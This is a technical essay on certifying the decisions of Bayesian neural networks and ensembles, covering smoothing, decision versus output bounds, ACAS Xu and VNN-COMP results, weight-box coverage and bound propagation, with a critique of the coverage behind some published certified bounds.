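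One experiment used recordings from a driving simulator, in which an oncoming driver either turns across the road or waits. It compared distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The distance was 5.18 with trimmed averaging and 3.80 with clustering, a 27% reduction. The abstract calls this the distance to the "groundtruth distribution", but the experiment measured the distance to the original model's own outputs under noise. The result therefore shows that clustering preserves the model's predictions better than trimmed averaging does, but not that those predictions match real drivers' behavior.

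A second test with these recordings examined decisions more directly. The car went ahead only if the model gave at least a 95% probability that the other driver would wait. Both cars went in 16.5% of 200 situations with trimmed averaging, 7.5% with plain averaging and 2.5% with clustering. Averaging hid the possibility that the other driver would turn, which made the model overconfident.

Figueiredo and colleagues report a 90% drop in simulated quadrotor collisions, but the drop is smaller in the one simulation they describe in detail, where 41 of 100 flights crashed with trimmed averaging and 10 with clustering. Without smoothing, 36 crashed, slightly fewer than with trimmed averaging. The certificate applies to each control command separately, so the crash counts for whole flights are test results and are not guaranteed.

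| Method | What is random | What the method guarantees | For which predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision robustness | Weights, averaged out | A safe decision at every input in T | The posterior average |
| Random-input verification | Input | A safe output with probability at least η | One fixed network |
| Cardelli and colleagues | Sampled networks | The share of networks that are robust throughout T, within θ, with confidence 1 − γ | Single networks from the posterior |
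| RAC-BNN | Sampled inputs and networks | The average of the worst α share of scores, within a margin, with confidence 1 − β | Single networks from the posterior |
| Randomised smoothing | Noise added to the input | The same class at every input within a radius, with confidence 1 − δ | The noise-averaged classifier |
| Clustered smoothing | Noise, weights and choice of cluster | A minimum probability of landing in the boxes, at every input within a radius, with confidence 1 − β | The clustered, noise-averaged predictor |

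## Bounds on raw outputs compared with bounds on the decision

Many verifiers bound a network's scores instead of its choice of class. An output-level certificate gives a proven range for each score over the whole input region:

Lᵢ ≤ yᵢ(x) ≤ Uᵢ for all x ∈ T

Here yᵢ is the score of class i. If the ranges are far enough apart, they also show which class has the highest score throughout T. If they overlap, they don't determine whether the decision is robust, even when every range is exact.

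### Large changes that do nothing and small ones that matter

Suppose a network gives two classes the scores (5, 1) for one image in T and (3, 1) for another. The first class's score is 2 lower for the second image, and its probability is 0.88 instead of 0.98, but the decision is the same. If the scores are (1.01, 1.00), lowering the first by just 0.02 changes the decision, although the first class's probability only falls from 0.5025 to 0.4975.

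A limit on how far the scores can move guarantees an unchanged decision only if the gap between the top two scores is large enough. If no score moves by more than δ from its value at x*, the leading score can fall by at most δ and a rival can rise by at most δ. The decision is therefore certain to stay the same if the gap at x* is larger than 2δ.

Such a limit can come from a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the scores never change by more than K times the change in the input. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), multiplying these constants across layers gives a pessimistic bound. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, K is 1,024. At a radius of 2/255, each score could move by about 8, so the certificate would need a gap of more than 16, even if no actual change is doubled by all ten layers.

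Scores can also move together. Suppose a brighter image raises the scores from (2, 1) to (8, 7). Each score's range is 6 wide, but the first class always leads by 1. Its probability stays at 0.73 because the softmax gives the same result when every score rises by the same amount.

### Separate ranges and differences

The usual test is the one already used for averaged probabilities: class c is the decision throughout T if its lower bound exceeds the upper bound of every other class. This separate-bounds test is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose that across T, the class probabilities run in a straight line between these two points:

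| | Class one | Class two | Class three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One end | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Other end | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Range | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.00 to 0.25 |

The lower bound for class one is 0.40 and the upper bound for class two is 0.45, so the test fails. But these two values occur at opposite ends of the line. If t runs from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, the lead of class one over class two is

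(0.40 + 0.15t) − (0.35 + 0.10t) = 0.05 + 0.05t

This is never below 0.05. The lead over class three is 0.15 + 0.40t, which is never below 0.15. Class one is therefore the decision throughout T. Tightening the ranges could not have shown this, because they are already exact.

A bound on the difference does show it. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, state local robustness in this form, requiring for every input in T that

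min over j ≠ c of ( y_c(x) − y_j(x) ) > 0

With exact bounds, this difference test is necessary as well as sufficient, apart from ties. If the smallest difference for some class j is negative, there is an input at which j beats c. (For the probabilities of two classes, which sum to 1, the two tests are equivalent.)

The choice of c determines which claim the test supports. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same margin with the sign reversed. Its reference class can be either the correct label, which gives the absolute condition from earlier, or the model's own prediction at the centre of the region, which gives the relative one.

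Bounding the difference between two outputs takes little extra work, because a network's last layer is usually linear and a verifier can subtract one class's weights from another's before computing bounds. Suppose y₁ = 3h + 0.5 and y₂ = 2h, where h is a hidden value between 0 and 1. The outputs' separate ranges, 0.5 to 3.5 and 0 to 2, overlap, but their difference is h + 0.5, which is at least 0.5, so y₁ is always larger. For a Bayesian network, the difference must be between averaged probabilities. Berrada and colleagues also state their specification as a difference.

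### Averaging before or after the softmax

With a single network, it doesn't matter whether a verifier compares raw scores or probabilities. With several networks it can reverse the result:

| | Share of networks | Raw scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | (10, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Group B | 60% | (0, 3) | (0.05, 0.95) |
| Average | | (4.0, 1.8) | (0.43, 0.57) |

The mean scores favour class one, but the mean probabilities favour class two. If group A's score were 1,000 instead of 10, the mean score for class one would be 400, but its mean probability would still be 0.43. A network's raw scores have no upper limit, but its probabilities can't exceed 1, which limits its influence on the mean probability.

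The decision under the 0-1 loss depends on the posterior predictive distribution, which averages probabilities. Wicker and colleagues therefore apply the softmax to each network's scores before averaging. A proof that class one has the highest mean score throughout T would be valid, but it would certify the wrong class for this decision.

Some systems average the networks' raw scores. This is equivalent to raising each network's probability for a class to the power of that network's weight, multiplying the results across networks, and rescaling so that the class probabilities sum to 1. A class that one network almost rules out then gets a low combined probability. In the example, group A gives class two a probability of 0.00005, so the combined probability of class two is 0.10. Bounds on the mean scores are the right ones for these systems.

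### Certifying an ensemble one network at a time

If every network in an ensemble ranks class c first throughout T, their average does too. This is a special case of the earlier result for P_safe = 1. The averaged lead of c over any other class is a weighted average of the networks' leads, which are all positive. The same argument works for raw scores, so when all the networks agree, the stage at which their outputs are averaged doesn't affect the decision.

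This lets engineers use ordinary verifiers on Bayesian models whose posterior is a finite set of networks, such as one produced by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They can check each network separately with existing software.

However, all the networks must rank the same class first. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses the definition of local robustness common to most verifiers: a network must give every input in the ball the same class as the input at the centre. An ensemble of networks that all pass this test can still change its decision. Suppose network A always chooses class one, with a probability that ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 over T, and network B always chooses class two, giving class one a probability of 0.3. The average probability for class one then ranges from 0.45 to 0.60, so the ensemble's decision changes somewhere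 in T even though neither network's does.

The converse is false, because the decision can be safe even when individual networks are not, as in the earlier examples. If three equally weighted networks assign class c probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 throughout T, the average is about 0.73 and the decision is always c, even if the third network always ranks another class first. A failed check on one network therefore doesn't prove that the decision isn't robust.

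Large enough margins in most of an ensemble's networks can guarantee its decision even when a few networks can't be verified. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted networks give c a lead in probability of at least 0.12 over every other class, and nothing is known about the tenth. In the worst case, the tenth gives c a probability of 0 and a rival a probability of 1. The averaged lead is still at least 0.9 × 0.12 − 0.1 = 0.008, so the decision is c. With two classes, a lead of 0.25 in a network's raw scores is enough to guarantee the 0.12 lead in probability.

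Another option is to combine the ensemble into one large network that runs the members side by side, applies the softmax to each and averages the results. A verifier that can handle the softmax could then bound the averaged difference directly, but the combined network's size is a drawback. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the early verifier of that name, reports a related experiment that joined two copies of a network to compare their outputs. This doubled the number of ReLU units and also removed the restriction to a small input region, and the proofs succeeded only for small networks.

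### Decision properties and output properties in ACAS Xu

Ten properties of the aircraft system ACAS Xu show both kinds of claim in practice. The system uses 45 networks with fixed weights, each with 300 ReLU units. A network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The advisory with the lowest score is the best, so the tests above apply with the signs reversed. *Reluplex* defines the properties as follows:

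| | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear" at most 1,500 |
| 2 | Same as 1 | "Clear" does not have the highest score |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | "Clear" does not have the lowest score |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly | "Clear" does not have the lowest score |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" has the lowest score |
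| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear" has the lowest score |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn has the lowest score |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear" or "weak left" has the lowest score |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right" | "Strong left" has the lowest score |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear" has the lowest score |

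Properties 3 to 10 concern the decision. Each requires the best advisory to belong to a set of acceptable ones, such as the four turns in property 3.

Property 1 limits the score for "clear", but the advice is whichever option scores lowest. If "clear" scores 1,400 and "weak left" scores 1,200, the property holds even though the aircraft turns. The property can also fail when the advice is "clear", for example if "clear" scores 1,600 and everything else scores 2,000.

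Property 2 concerns the ranking, but it requires only that "clear" not be the worst advisory, so it doesn't determine the best one. A violation is more informative. It means "clear" has the highest score, and the system doesn't give the advisory with the highest score unless all five are tied.

The published results for properties 1 and 2 show that a cap on an action's score can hold while the system advises a different action. Both properties cover the same inputs. The verifier proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It found violations of property 2 in 35 of the 36 networks tested. At least 31 networks must therefore satisfy property 1 and violate property 2. In each of these, the score for "clear" never exceeds 1,500 on the covered inputs, but for some input it is the worst of the five and the system advises a turn. The researchers judged this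 acceptable because the 36 networks are used after a turn, and the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice.

A violation of property 8 was more serious because it revealed an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. The researchers planned to retrain the network.

### When a range of outputs is more useful

A decision certificate gives only a label or a set of labels, which may not be enough for a program that uses the model's output. Suppose a classifier provably chooses "speed limit" throughout T, and a separate planning program slows the car whenever the probability of a stop sign is above 0.2. The certificate doesn't establish whether the car will slow down, because the probability of a stop sign could be 0.01 or 0.45. An upper bound of 0.15 on that probability throughout T would prove that the program won't slow the car for a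 stop sign.

Some benchmarks in the 2026 verification contest combine requirements on the raw outputs with requirements on the decision. Ladner and colleagues describe one, based on the object detector YOLO, in which at least one of the network's bounding boxes must identify the same object, with confidence above a set threshold, under every allowed change to the image. Another benchmark covers networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, and several of its specifications require the estimate to stay within an expected range. For a regression network with fixed weights and squared loss, the output is also the decision, so bounding the output also bounds the decision.

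Ranges of raw scores are a poor substitute for bounds on probabilities. When the scores rise together from (2, 1) to (8, 7), the probability of the first class stays at 0.73. A bound computed from the two ranges alone must also cover a score of 2 against a score of 7, which would give a probability of 0.007. Even an exact bound on a probability describes only the model's confidence, which may be too high.

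A bound on the decision is enough if the next component uses only the chosen label. In ACAS Xu, the previous advisory helps determine which of the 45 networks runs next, so a decision certificate for one step narrows down the networks that can run in the following step.

### Verifiers for fixed weights in 2025 and 2026

Verifying networks with fixed weights has become much faster since 2017. Reluplex took about ten days of computing time to answer 166 questions about the ten ACAS Xu properties, and it timed out on five more. In the 2026 contest, three tools answered all 186 questions in a slightly larger set within a limit of 116 seconds per question. Newer hardware presumably accounts for part of the gain.

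The robustness questions in the contests are directly about decisions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that a robustness property holds if no input in the region leads the network to predict another class.

The leading tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound, the same splitting of ReLU units into cases that *BaB-prob* uses for random inputs. Suppose the lead of class c is

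0.4 + ReLU(z) − 0.8z

with z between −1 and 1. A method that bounds the terms separately allows the lead to fall to −0.4. If z is at least 0, however, ReLU(z) equals z and the lead is 0.4 + 0.2z. If z is negative, ReLU(z) is 0 and the lead is 0.4 − 0.8z. The lead is at least 0.4 in both cases, which completes the proof.

Each further split can double the number of cases, so much current research aims to reduce the work. Ren and colleagues skip intermediate splits that are unlikely to settle a case, which cuts the average time by 17% to 30%. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen verify the balls around similar images together, which makes the analysis 2.3 times as fast on average. Still, complete verifiers can take exponential time, and incomplete ones lose precision as networks get deeper or the radius grows. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks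 are usually sound but incomplete.

The α,β-CROWN verifier won the contest in both 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. That figure flatters the field somewhat, because 1,080 of the questions concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Results on other benchmarks varied widely:

| Benchmark in 2026 | Questions | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted by α,β-CROWN |
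|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Image classifiers trained to be easier to certify | 60 | 27 | 11 |
| Binary networks for traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The VGG16 result shows that a network's size alone does not rule out a proof, but in some of these questions only a single pixel can change. The 60 questions about certified classifiers deliberately include 18 hard ones, which α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to answer in 1,000 seconds. No tool proved robustness in any of the traffic-sign questions.

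Vibecheck, the tool in second place, settled 3,108 questions without a wrong answer. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Its success makes independent checks more important, since people may understand code written this way less well. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the contest has no equivalent check for an answer of "true". The organisers hope to require proofs that other software can check.

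Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the software that runs the network rounds its results, so the two can differ on which class scores highest when two scores are nearly equal. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose outputs miss the required condition by at most 0.0001 earns full points, but it can't count as evidence against a tool that proved the property.

Certification methods still largely can't handle language models. One contest benchmark uses vision transformers, which share the basic design of language models, but its two networks have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Another benchmark includes some larger image generators that contain vision transformers, but these have only five input values. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified bounds for attention in individual layers of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2,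 a 2019 language model. These bounds cover only part of the model's internal computation, so they don't certify its choice of the next word.

Text also makes the input region harder to handle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* notes that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length, and a verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. To cover many sequences at once, a proof needs a region with enough structure, such as the set of all sequences that follow a given grammar.

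None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a network with a probability distribution over its weights. The contest results therefore apply to Bayesian networks only indirectly, through checks on individual sampled networks or on an ensemble written as one large network.

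## Proving decision robustness by dividing the weight space

A Gaussian posterior contains infinitely many networks, so a verifier can't check them one at a time. Wicker and colleagues enclose part of the weight space in boxes, bound the outputs of all the networks in each box at once, and combine the results into a bound on the average that determines the decision.

### The bound on the average

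To find a lower bound on the averaged probability of class c, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a setting of the weights from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight vary by a fixed number of its standard deviations in either direction.
3. Calculate the posterior probability of the box.
4. Find a lower bound on the probability of class c that is valid for every network in the box and every input in T.
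5. Repeat with new draws, keeping the boxes disjoint.
6. Multiply each box's lower bound by the box's probability, and add up the results. Assume that every network outside the boxes gives class c a probability of 0.

Let J₁ to J_n be the boxes, P(Jᵢ) their posterior probabilities and mᵢ the lower bounds from step 4. Let s_min be the lowest value the output can ever take, which is 0 for a class probability. The bound is then

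D_c(lower) = Σ P(Jᵢ) mᵢ + s_min (1 − Σ P(Jᵢ))

The proof takes a few lines. Pick any input x in T. The averaged output is an integral over the whole weight space, which we can split into one integral for each box and one for the remaining region R:

E[ s_c(f(x, w)) ] = Σ ∫_Jᵢ s_c(f(x, w)) p(w | D) dw + ∫_R s_c(f(x, w)) p(w | D) dw

Inside Jᵢ the output is at least mᵢ, so the integral over Jᵢ is at least mᵢ P(Jᵢ). In R the output is at least s_min, so the last integral is at least s_min P(R). Adding these bounds gives D_c(lower), which doesn't depend on x and is therefore a lower bound for every input in T. The upper bound is derived the same way, using the highest output in each box and a value of 1 for every network outside the boxes.

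For example, suppose two boxes have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and their networks give the right class at least 0.8 and 0.7. The remaining 0.1 of the posterior counts as 0:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.68

With two classes, the wrong class can have at most 0.32, so the decision is right throughout T. Now suppose the same minima apply, but the boxes have probabilities of only 0.3 and 0.2:

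0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.38

This leaves the decision uncertified, but it isn't evidence against the model, because the networks outside the boxes may be just as good as those inside. If they are, the averaged probability is at least 0.76.

No choice of networks could have made the proof succeed in the second case. Let the coverage C be the total probability of the boxes. Each mᵢ is at most 1, so the lower bound for the right class is at most C. The upper bound for any other class is at least 1 − C, because every network outside the boxes might choose that class. The lower bound can therefore exceed the upper bound only if C is above one half. Bounding the difference between two averaged probabilities doesn't lower this threshold, since each network outside the boxes could have a difference of −1. Proving that no class has a probability above τ requires boxes that cover at least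 1 − τ of the posterior.

Full coverage doesn't make the bound exact, because the method looks for the worst input in each box separately. In the earlier example, two equally probable networks give the right class 0.3 and 0.9 on one image, and 0.9 and 0.3 on another. If each network has its own box, both minima are 0.3, so the bound is 0.3 although the average is 0.6 for both images. More boxes wouldn't help, but treating the two images as separate input regions would give 0.6 for each. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds need not approach the true values as the number of boxes grows. They attribute this to errors in bound propagation, but the bound in this example stays at 0.3 even though every range is exact.

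### Boxes that overlap

Boxes around random draws often overlap, even though two boxes overlap only if their ranges overlap for every weight. With 1,000 independent weights and boxes that extend 2.5 standard deviations in each direction, two boxes overlap about two-thirds of the time.

Suppose the boxes with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 share a region with a probability of 0.2. Together they cover 0.7 of the posterior instead of 0.9. Assigning the shared region to the first box, which has the higher minimum, gives a bound of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54. Counting it twice would give 0.68, which is too high to be a valid bound.

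Wicker and colleagues correct for overlaps with the Bonferroni inequalities. These start from the sum of the boxes' probabilities, subtract the probabilities of all pairwise overlaps, add those of all triple overlaps, and so on. Stopping after a subtraction gives a lower bound on the coverage, and stopping after an addition gives an upper bound. Each overlap is itself a box, so its probability is easy to calculate. (The formula in their appendix has its signs reversed. As printed, it subtracts the boxes' own probabilities and adds the pairwise overlaps.)

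### Interval propagation with uncertain weights

Step 4 requires a range for the output when both the weights and the input can vary. The simplest way to find one is interval propagation, which calculates a range for every unit in the first layer and uses these ranges as the inputs to the next layer.

Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a function such as ReLU. With fixed weights, only the inputs have ranges. In a weight box, each product has two uncertain factors. Suppose a weight w lies in [0.9, 1.1] and an input x in [1, 2]. If we hold one factor fixed, the product changes in a straight line as the other varies, so its lowest and highest values occur at corners of the rectangle of possible pairs:

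| | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| w = 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The product therefore lies in [0.9, 2.2]. All four corners matter because weights and inputs can be negative, and then the largest factors may not give the largest product.

Suppose the bias in the example lies in [−0.6, −0.4]. Adding lower end to lower end and upper end to upper end gives [0.3, 1.8]. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so we only need to apply it to the two ends. Both are positive, so the range stays the same. If the next weight lies in [−0.6, −0.4], the four corner products are −0.18, −1.08, −0.12 and −0.72, so the new range is [−1.08, −0.12]. Adding a final bias in [1.0, 1.2] gives an output between −0.08 and 1.08.

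For a classifier, the last step converts the ranges of the scores into a bound on a probability. If Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the lower and upper bounds on the score of class i, the worst case for class c combines its own lowest score with the highest score of every other class:

m = exp(L_c) / ( exp(L_c) + Σ exp(U_j) )

where the sum covers the other classes. If the right class scores between 2 and 3 and its only rival between 0 and 1, m is e² / (e² + e), or about 0.73.

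The range in the small network above is exact because every uncertain quantity appears only once. Most networks use the same input in many units, and interval propagation treats each use as if it varied independently. Suppose one hidden unit computes wx and another passes on x, with the same ranges as before, and the output is the first minus the second. Interval propagation subtracts [1, 2] from [0.9, 2.2] and gets [−1.1, 1.2]. But the output equals (w − 1)x, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the computed range is almost six times as wide as the true one.

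### Linear propagation

Linear propagation avoids much of this error by tracking how each unit depends on the input and the weights. For each unit, it stores two linear functions instead of two numbers. One function never exceeds the unit's value, and the other is never below it.

A product of two variables is not linear, so the method needs linear bounds for it. Wicker and colleagues use inequalities that McCormick published in 1976. Let w lie in [w_L, w_U] and x in [x_L, x_U]. Neither w − w_L nor x − x_L can be negative, so their product can't be negative either:

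(w − w_L)(x − x_L) ≥ 0

Multiplying out and rearranging gives a lower bound on wx:

wx ≥ w_L x + x_L w − w_L x_L

The same argument with w_U − w in place of w − w_L gives an upper bound:

wx ≤ w_U x + x_L w − w_U x_L

For the ranges in the example, these become

0.9x + w − 0.9 ≤ wx ≤ 1.1x + w − 1.1

Subtracting x from all three parts shows that the output wx − x lies between −0.1x + w − 0.9 and 0.1x + w − 1.1. The lower bound is smallest at x = 2 and w = 0.9, where it equals −0.2. The upper bound is largest at x = 2 and w = 1.1, where it equals 0.2. Linear propagation finds the exact range here because it partly cancels x before computing the extremes.

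The linear functions aren't always this accurate. At w = 1.1 and x = 2, the lower function gives 2.0, but the product is 2.2. The largest error is the width of the weight's range times the width of the input's range, here 0.2 × 1, so narrow weight boxes keep the error small.

Linear propagation can give a looser bound than the corner rule if an input can be negative. When both factors lie in [−1, 1], the product is never below −1, but the lower function falls to −3. This problem doesn't arise for ReLU outputs, which are never negative. In other cases, a verifier can compute both ranges and keep their intersection.

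The activation function also needs linear bounds. If z lies between −1 and 1, for instance, ReLU(z) is at least 0 and at most 0.5z + 0.5. The method combines these linear bounds layer by layer into bounds on the final output in terms of the original input and all the weights. The lowest and highest values of these final bounds over T and the box are then easy to calculate.

Linear propagation is more precise than interval propagation but slower. For a network with K hidden layers whose largest weight matrix has n rows and m columns, the time per box is proportional to Knm for interval propagation and K²nm for linear propagation. The difference is small for one hidden layer but much larger for ten. The total time is also proportional to the number of boxes. In the experiments of Wicker and colleagues, certifying one handwritten digit with interval propagation and five boxes took about 25 seconds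 on a single processor core.

### How much of the posterior the boxes cover

The bound depends on the boxes' probabilities as well as their outputs. If a Gaussian posterior treats the weights as independent, the probability of a box is a product with one factor for each weight. In their 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues give a formula equivalent to

P(J) = Π [ Φ((uⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ) − Φ((lⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ) ]

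Weight j has mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, and ranges from lⱼ to uⱼ within the box. If a box extends one standard deviation on either side of the mean for one weight and two for another, its probability is 0.683 × 0.954, or about 0.65.

A box's probability is a product with one factor below 1 for each weight, so it shrinks quickly as the number of weights grows. As we saw for P_safe, the range within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean contains 0.9876 of a weight's probability, but a box built from such ranges for 1,000 weights contains about four millionths of the posterior.

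That is the best case, because the method places its boxes around random draws instead of the mean. If a drawn weight lies one standard deviation above its mean, the range extends from 1.5 standard deviations below the mean to 3.5 above it and contains only 0.933 of the probability. Averaged over all draws, the figure is 0.923. A randomly placed box with 1,000 weights therefore has an average probability of

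0.923^1000 ≈ 10⁻³⁵

More boxes can't make up for this. Wicker and colleagues estimate that the number of boxes has to grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons. Batten and colleagues argue that it has to grow exponentially with the number of parameters if the boxes keep the same width in standard deviations. The formula supports exponential growth. With 1,000 weights, no box of this width has a probability above 0.0000038, so it takes more than 130,000 boxes to cover half the posterior. With 2,000 weights, it takes more than 35 billion.

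The settings in the preprint fall far short of this. The table shows the most of the posterior that the boxes could cover in three of the preprint's experiments, even if every box were centred on the mean and none overlapped. The last column shows how far a single box around the mean would have to extend to cover 90% of the posterior.

| Experiment | Weights | Boxes | Half-width in standard deviations | Coverage below | Half-width needed for 90% |
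|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | about 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 101,770 | 5 | 2.5 | 10⁻⁵⁵¹ | 4.9 |
| Traffic signs | 471,000 | 3 | 3 | 10⁻⁵⁵² | 5.2 |

The upper and lower bounds should therefore be almost 1 apart, as in the collision-avoidance study. But Wicker and colleagues report lower bounds such as 0.81 for the speed limit sign, which would require at least 81% coverage.

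The algorithm as printed would make the gap even larger. It sets the half-width of each range to a chosen multiple of Σ, which it defines as the posterior variance, but the experiment descriptions give the width in standard deviations. For a weight with a standard deviation of 0.001, the variance is 0.000001, so a half-width of 2.5 variances would be only 0.0025 standard deviations. This may just be a notation error.

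The version published in 2024 does not resolve the discrepancy, since it contains the same bound and algorithm, again with the variance. In new tests on collision avoidance, Wicker and colleagues find that more and wider boxes raise the lower bounds. They report that even one box of a suitable width can prove that P_safe is at least 0.8. That is possible in principle, because a box around the mean covers 80% of a posterior with 1,000 weights if it extends about 3.7 standard deviations in each direction. But they don't report in the main text how much of the posterior the boxes covered in any experiment, or explain how narrower boxes could have produced the preprint's figures.

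An error like the one Batten and colleagues found in the 2020 code could be responsible. Or the software may have averaged the boxes' lower bounds without counting the networks outside them as 0, in which case the results would describe only the networks inside the boxes. I know of no published evidence for either explanation, so I would treat the figures as unproven.

The bounds may still be true. In an appendix, Wicker and colleagues attacked the averaged prediction for one digit 100 times, using 25 steps of projected gradient descent each time. Every result fell between their upper and lower bounds. This is only weak evidence for the lower bound, though a single attack that pushed the probability below it would have refuted it.

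### Fewer and wider boxes

A possible remedy is to use one wide box, which can cover far more than any practical number of narrow ones. The last column of the table shows that the half-width needed for 90% coverage rises only from 3.9 to 5.2 standard deviations as the number of weights rises from 1,000 to 471,000.

The difficulty, as with P_safe, is that a wider box also has a wider output range. How much this matters depends on the spread of the posterior. A digit image has 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. If each weight has a standard deviation of 0.00001, a half-width of 4.9 standard deviations can change the input to a first-layer unit by at most

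784 × 4.9 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.04

With a standard deviation of 0.001, the limit is about 3.8, which could easily switch the unit on or off. The two standard deviations are roughly those of the narrow and broad digit models that Batten and colleagues tested. A single wide box might be enough for a valid certificate for the narrow models, but the output range for the broad ones would probably be too wide to prove anything.

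Results in the published version partly support this trade-off. On handwritten digits, one training method consistently gave lower proven values of P_safe than the others. Wicker and colleagues suggest that this method's posterior has a larger variance, which makes the weight ranges wider and the output bounds looser.

Batten and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about their own methods, which enlarge a box until a safety check fails. As the number of parameters grows, large boxes matter more and extra boxes help less, so the result depends increasingly on whether bound propagation can handle a large box. Bound propagation also becomes less precise as networks grow. They expect tighter verification methods to help with both problems.

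### Regression and sampled posteriors

Wicker and colleagues write that the bound for regression follows in the same way, but a regression network's output has no lowest possible value, so s_min is minus infinity. The lower bound on the mean is then also minus infinity, and the upper bound is plus infinity, unless the boxes cover the entire posterior, which no finite number of boxes can do for a Gaussian.

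The true mean is still finite, because the output of a ReLU network grows no faster than a power of the size of its weights, while the Gaussian probability of very large weights falls much faster. One could use this to limit the contribution of the networks outside the boxes, but the preprint's bound doesn't.

A simpler solution, as for P_safe, is to clip each network's output before averaging, which makes s_min finite. Absolute loss also avoids the problem, because bounding the median output requires only that the boxes cover more than half of the posterior. The preprint doesn't show how the mean behaves in practice, because its regression experiments certify only P_safe.

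A posterior made of samples, such as one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, avoids the coverage problem because each "box" can be a single point with a half-width of zero. If the posterior consists of 100 equally weighted networks, each point has a probability of 0.01, and checking all of them gives full coverage. The points don't overlap, and the weights are fixed while the verifier bounds each network's output. Once every point is checked, no probability remains outside the boxes to make a regression bound infinite.

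The verifier must check enough of the networks. If it checks only 40 of the 100, coverage is 40%, too low to certify any classification by this method. Similarly, Wicker and colleagues report in the published version that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needed many more samples than variational inference because each of its samples covers only a small, fixed share of the posterior.

The remedy suggested earlier for systems that average a few networks was to draw a fixed set of networks from a Gaussian posterior and use only those. This has the same benefits, but the average of that set may be a worse approximation of the true posterior.

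### Digits and unfamiliar images

The preprint's 2023 image experiments show what the researchers hoped the method could do. Because of the coverage problem, however, the stated settings don't support the reported bounds.

The digit classifier had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units. Wicker and colleagues trained it with a method introduced in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021). The method takes into account both how well each setting of the weights classifies the training images and how badly it could do on the worst image in a ball around each training image. It estimates this worst case with bound propagation, which probably favours networks that are easy to certify later.

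This classifier's mean lower bound over 1,000 digits stayed above 0.5 up to a radius of 0.075. Wicker and colleagues describe this as comparable to results for ordinary networks, which keep around 70% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.05. The comparison is not very informative because it sets an average of probability bounds against a share of images.

When the same classifier was tested on unaltered pictures of clothing, it never gave any digit a probability above about 0.25. The guarantee that it stays unsure up to a radius of 0.06 appears to rest on the mean and standard deviation of the bounds over 1,000 pictures, so it may not apply to every picture. The guarantee would require 60% coverage even if the output bound were perfect for every network in the boxes.

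### Traffic signs

To test how the method scales, Wicker and colleagues used colour images of two traffic signs, the 50 km/h speed limit and the construction warning. They used 5,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing, and a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.

| | Accuracy on test images | Images certified at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| With robust training | 72% | 53.8% of 250 |
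| Without robust training | 98% | None of those tested |

(There are small inconsistencies in these figures. The preprint later gives the accuracy as 74%, and 53.8% of 250 is 134.5 images.)

Robust training made certification possible but lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points, to 72%. That is poor, because guessing between two signs would be right about half the time. Wicker and colleagues say that a model like this is not good enough to deploy. The lack of certificates for the model without robust training doesn't show that it was easy to attack, because the output ranges may have been too wide to certify it.

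The published version replaces this test with a three-sign problem and a model that is 96% accurate. Its guarantees are informative only up to a radius of 0.001, about an eighth of the earlier radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is roughly a quarter of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Images stored on that scale can change only in whole steps, so no other such image lies within the radius, and the certificate covers almost nothing an attacker could do by editing the image file.

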